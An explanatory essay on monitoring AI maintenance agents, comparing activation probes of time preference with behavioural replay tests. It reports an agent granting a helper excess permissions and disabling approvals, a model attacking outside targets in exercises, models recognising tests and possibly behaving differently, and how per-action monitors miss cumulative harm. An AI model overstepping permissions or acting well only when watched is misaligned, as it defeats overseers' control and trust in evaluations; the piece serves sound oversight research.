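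Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found more continuity. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks, estimated how much each model favoured each task, and trained a probe to predict those values in the model's default assistant persona. They then tested the probe on other personas. An "evil" persona's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15), but the probe's predictions still correlated positively with the evil persona's preferences (+0.24). Steering Gemma along the probe's direction moved how often it chose the promoted task from about 5 to 95 per cent, averaged over six personas.

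A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation, so this signal does not capture much of what the evil persona prefers. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* called the representation "largely shared across personas" in an earlier abstract, but now claims only that some preference information transfers. The same steering methods did not work on Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe also failed to transfer between that model's assistant and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. A company that fine-tunes a model to manage buildings would therefore need to retest its probe afterwards.

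The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Under the evil persona, Gilg and colleagues' probe rated harmful tasks above harmless ones, as the persona's preferences would suggest. A preference probe's reading should change with the role in this way, though the same change would be a fault in a probe for facts. Someone monitoring a maintenance agent would want both probes, because the agent's estimate of when the roof will fail should stay the same in every role, while the weight it gives to that failure may change.

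### A repair deferred every week

Suppose a maintenance agent reviews a building once a week. Repairing the roof costs $2,000, and each week of delay adds $100 of water damage. The agent runs on a model with no time preference, which counts a dollar of damage next year the same as a dollar today. It gets its forecasts from a tool that reports the damage expected over the next four weeks. The tool reports $400, so the agent defers the repair. The same thing happens every week, and after a year the leak has caused $5,200 of damage.

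This agent behaves as if it had a time horizon of four weeks because its forecasting tool is set to look only that far ahead. A perfect probe of the model would find nothing wrong with it. If the tool covered 26 weeks, it would report $2,600, and the same model would order the repair.

Other parts of the agent could cause the same delay:

| Part | Why the agent defers | A change that would reveal it |
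|---|---|---|
| Model | It gives later damage too little weight | State a full year's damage in the prompt: the agent still defers |
| Forecasting tool | It covers only four weeks | Extend the forecast to 26 weeks: the agent repairs |
| Notes | Each week's note replaces the last, so the total damage disappears | Restore the full history: the agent repairs |
| Spending rule | The agent may spend only $1,500 a week | Let it save unspent money: the agent repairs |

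Testing one part at a time can miss the cause. If the agent has both the four-week forecast and the spending rule, lengthening the forecast makes the repair look worthwhile, but the rule still blocks it. Loosening only the rule also fails, because the repair doesn't look worthwhile within four weeks. The agent makes the repair only when both are changed. Patching one component at a time can miss the cause in the same way when later layers depend on two components together.

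The model can also mistake an early judgement in the agent's notes for evidence. If the agent writes "minor leak, safe to defer" about a roof in week 1, the model may treat that as a finding in week 30, although nobody has looked at the roof since.

An agent can delegate its later decisions entirely. In a simulation based on real coding work at OpenAI, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing code and merge the result. Astra gave the helper wider permissions than the job needed and turned off approval for individual actions. A probe reading Astra's activations at that moment might have shown how it weighed convenience against later trouble, but it would have shown nothing about the choices the helper went on to make every hour.

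### Who can look inside

Anyone with enough computing power can record the activations of an open model. Only the developer can record those of a closed model, unless it gives others access, and even specialist testers may get little. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra for three days and could read the reasoning of the version it tested on two of those days. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it used figures for the older GPT-5.5 to compare how often the models mentioned being tested.

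Developers describe some of their own checks on model internals. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, its recognition that it may be in a test, and then auditing its behaviour. All Things How, a technology site, reports that the same kind of suppression increased deceptive behaviour more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. A third-party summary, *Section 4b*, describes analyses of model internals in the card for Claude Mythos Preview. That card's table of contents also lists large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning, so recording activations in bulk is practical for a developer.

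None of these checks is about time preference. The table of contents of Anthropic's September card lists sections on model internals and on which tasks the model prefers, but has no heading on how the model weighs sooner against later outcomes. OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives to reading a model's reasoning, including activation monitoring.

A developer could let outsiders test for time preference without giving them the model. The outsiders would supply prompts and a fixed method for training a probe, and the developer would run both and return the scores. To check the scores, the outsiders could include prompts with a known answer, such as one offering a payment that arrives after a strict deadline. The method might still fail on a large model, where signals of time preference may be harder to locate than in a small one.

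### A monitoring procedure

Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest monitoring a model's activations while it runs and intervening if they drift from the arrangement that researchers have mapped for the task. They have not built such a monitor. For a maintenance agent on an open model, a modest version might work like this:

1. Before deployment, the operator writes several hundred versions of the agent's real decisions, varying costs, dates and the order of the options. She trains a probe to predict the model's choices, and keeps some kinds of repair aside to test it.
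2. Whenever the agent defers or cancels a job, the program saves the full prompt, including notes and tool results, along with the model version, the written reasoning, the action and the activations from a few layers just before the reply.
3. The program compares the probe's reading with a simple formula based on the stated costs and dates, and flags large disagreements. It also flags any job whose deferrals have together cost more than the repair.
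4. For each flagged decision, the program runs the saved week again with the options reversed, a longer forecast or an explicit deadline.
5. A person reviews the results and later records what the delay actually cost.

Saving activations takes little storage if the operator knows which layers and positions to save. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, one layer's activations at one position are 2,560 numbers, or about 5 kilobytes at two bytes each. Saving five layers at one position per decision takes about 26 kilobytes. Saving all 36 layers for every token of a 10,000-token prompt would take about 1.8 gigabytes, so the operator has to choose the positions in advance and may choose the wrong ones.

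False alarms would cost more than storage. Suppose a company's agents defer 10,000 jobs a month and neglect later costs in 100 of them. A probe that catches 90 per cent of the bad deferrals and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others produces 90 correct flags and 495 false ones. If the reruns then confirm 80 per cent of the correct flags and 10 per cent of the false ones, the reviewer receives 72 real cases and about 50 false alarms. Many of the false alarms will be deferrals made for good reasons that the formula omits, such as a plan to demolish the building next month.

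Another difficulty is that a monitor may give low ratings to individual deferrals whose costs add up. OpenAI applies a monitor that reads reasoning and actions, but not activations, to all external use of Astra with tools. It rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, it rated 34 of Astra's responses at 3 or above and roughly 7,400 (13.62 per cent) at 1 or 2. It had given a 4 only by mistake or in artificial tests of the monitor itself. One deferred repair costs $100, so a monitor that rates actions one by one would put it near the bottom of such a scale, if it flagged it at all. The third step therefore adds up the cost of repeated deferrals.

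When the monitor finds a problem, the operator should correct the decision herself or change the tool or rule that caused it. Automatic steering would be risky because Lampinen and colleagues found that the effect of steering could reverse within a conversation.

### The case for testing behaviour alone

The operator could drop the probe and keep the reruns. The reruns test the whole agent, including its notes and tools, and they work on a closed model. They would also have exposed the four-week forecast, which no probe could have done. They measure the result in dollars of damage, so she doesn't have to interpret a direction in the activations.

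OpenAI's simulation shows that developers can replay past tasks on a large scale. OpenAI kept each past coding conversation up to the last turn and had the new model produce that turn with simulated tools. A judge model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. A property company could replay last year's maintenance decisions in the same way, changing only the forecast or the date.

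Behavioural tests can also point to a simple remedy. In the AI Security Institute's exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. If an operator finds that adding one sentence makes her agent repair roofs on time, she may not need to know which layer of the model the sentence affects.

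The main weakness is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6 per cent of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo's tests, Astra's figure was 41.1 per cent, and 50.6 per cent when it reasoned for longest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. These counts include only awareness that the models put into words. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's card underestimates the problem.

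An agent that defers repairs because it forecasts only a short way ahead has nothing to conceal and should do the same in a replay. But a scheming agent might behave patiently only during tests, and a time-preference probe isn't yet good enough to expose it. Anthropic's experiment with Opus 4.6 suggests a more immediate use for access to an agent's internals. A developer could inhibit the model's recognition of tests, then rerun the replays to see whether the agent still repairs the roof.
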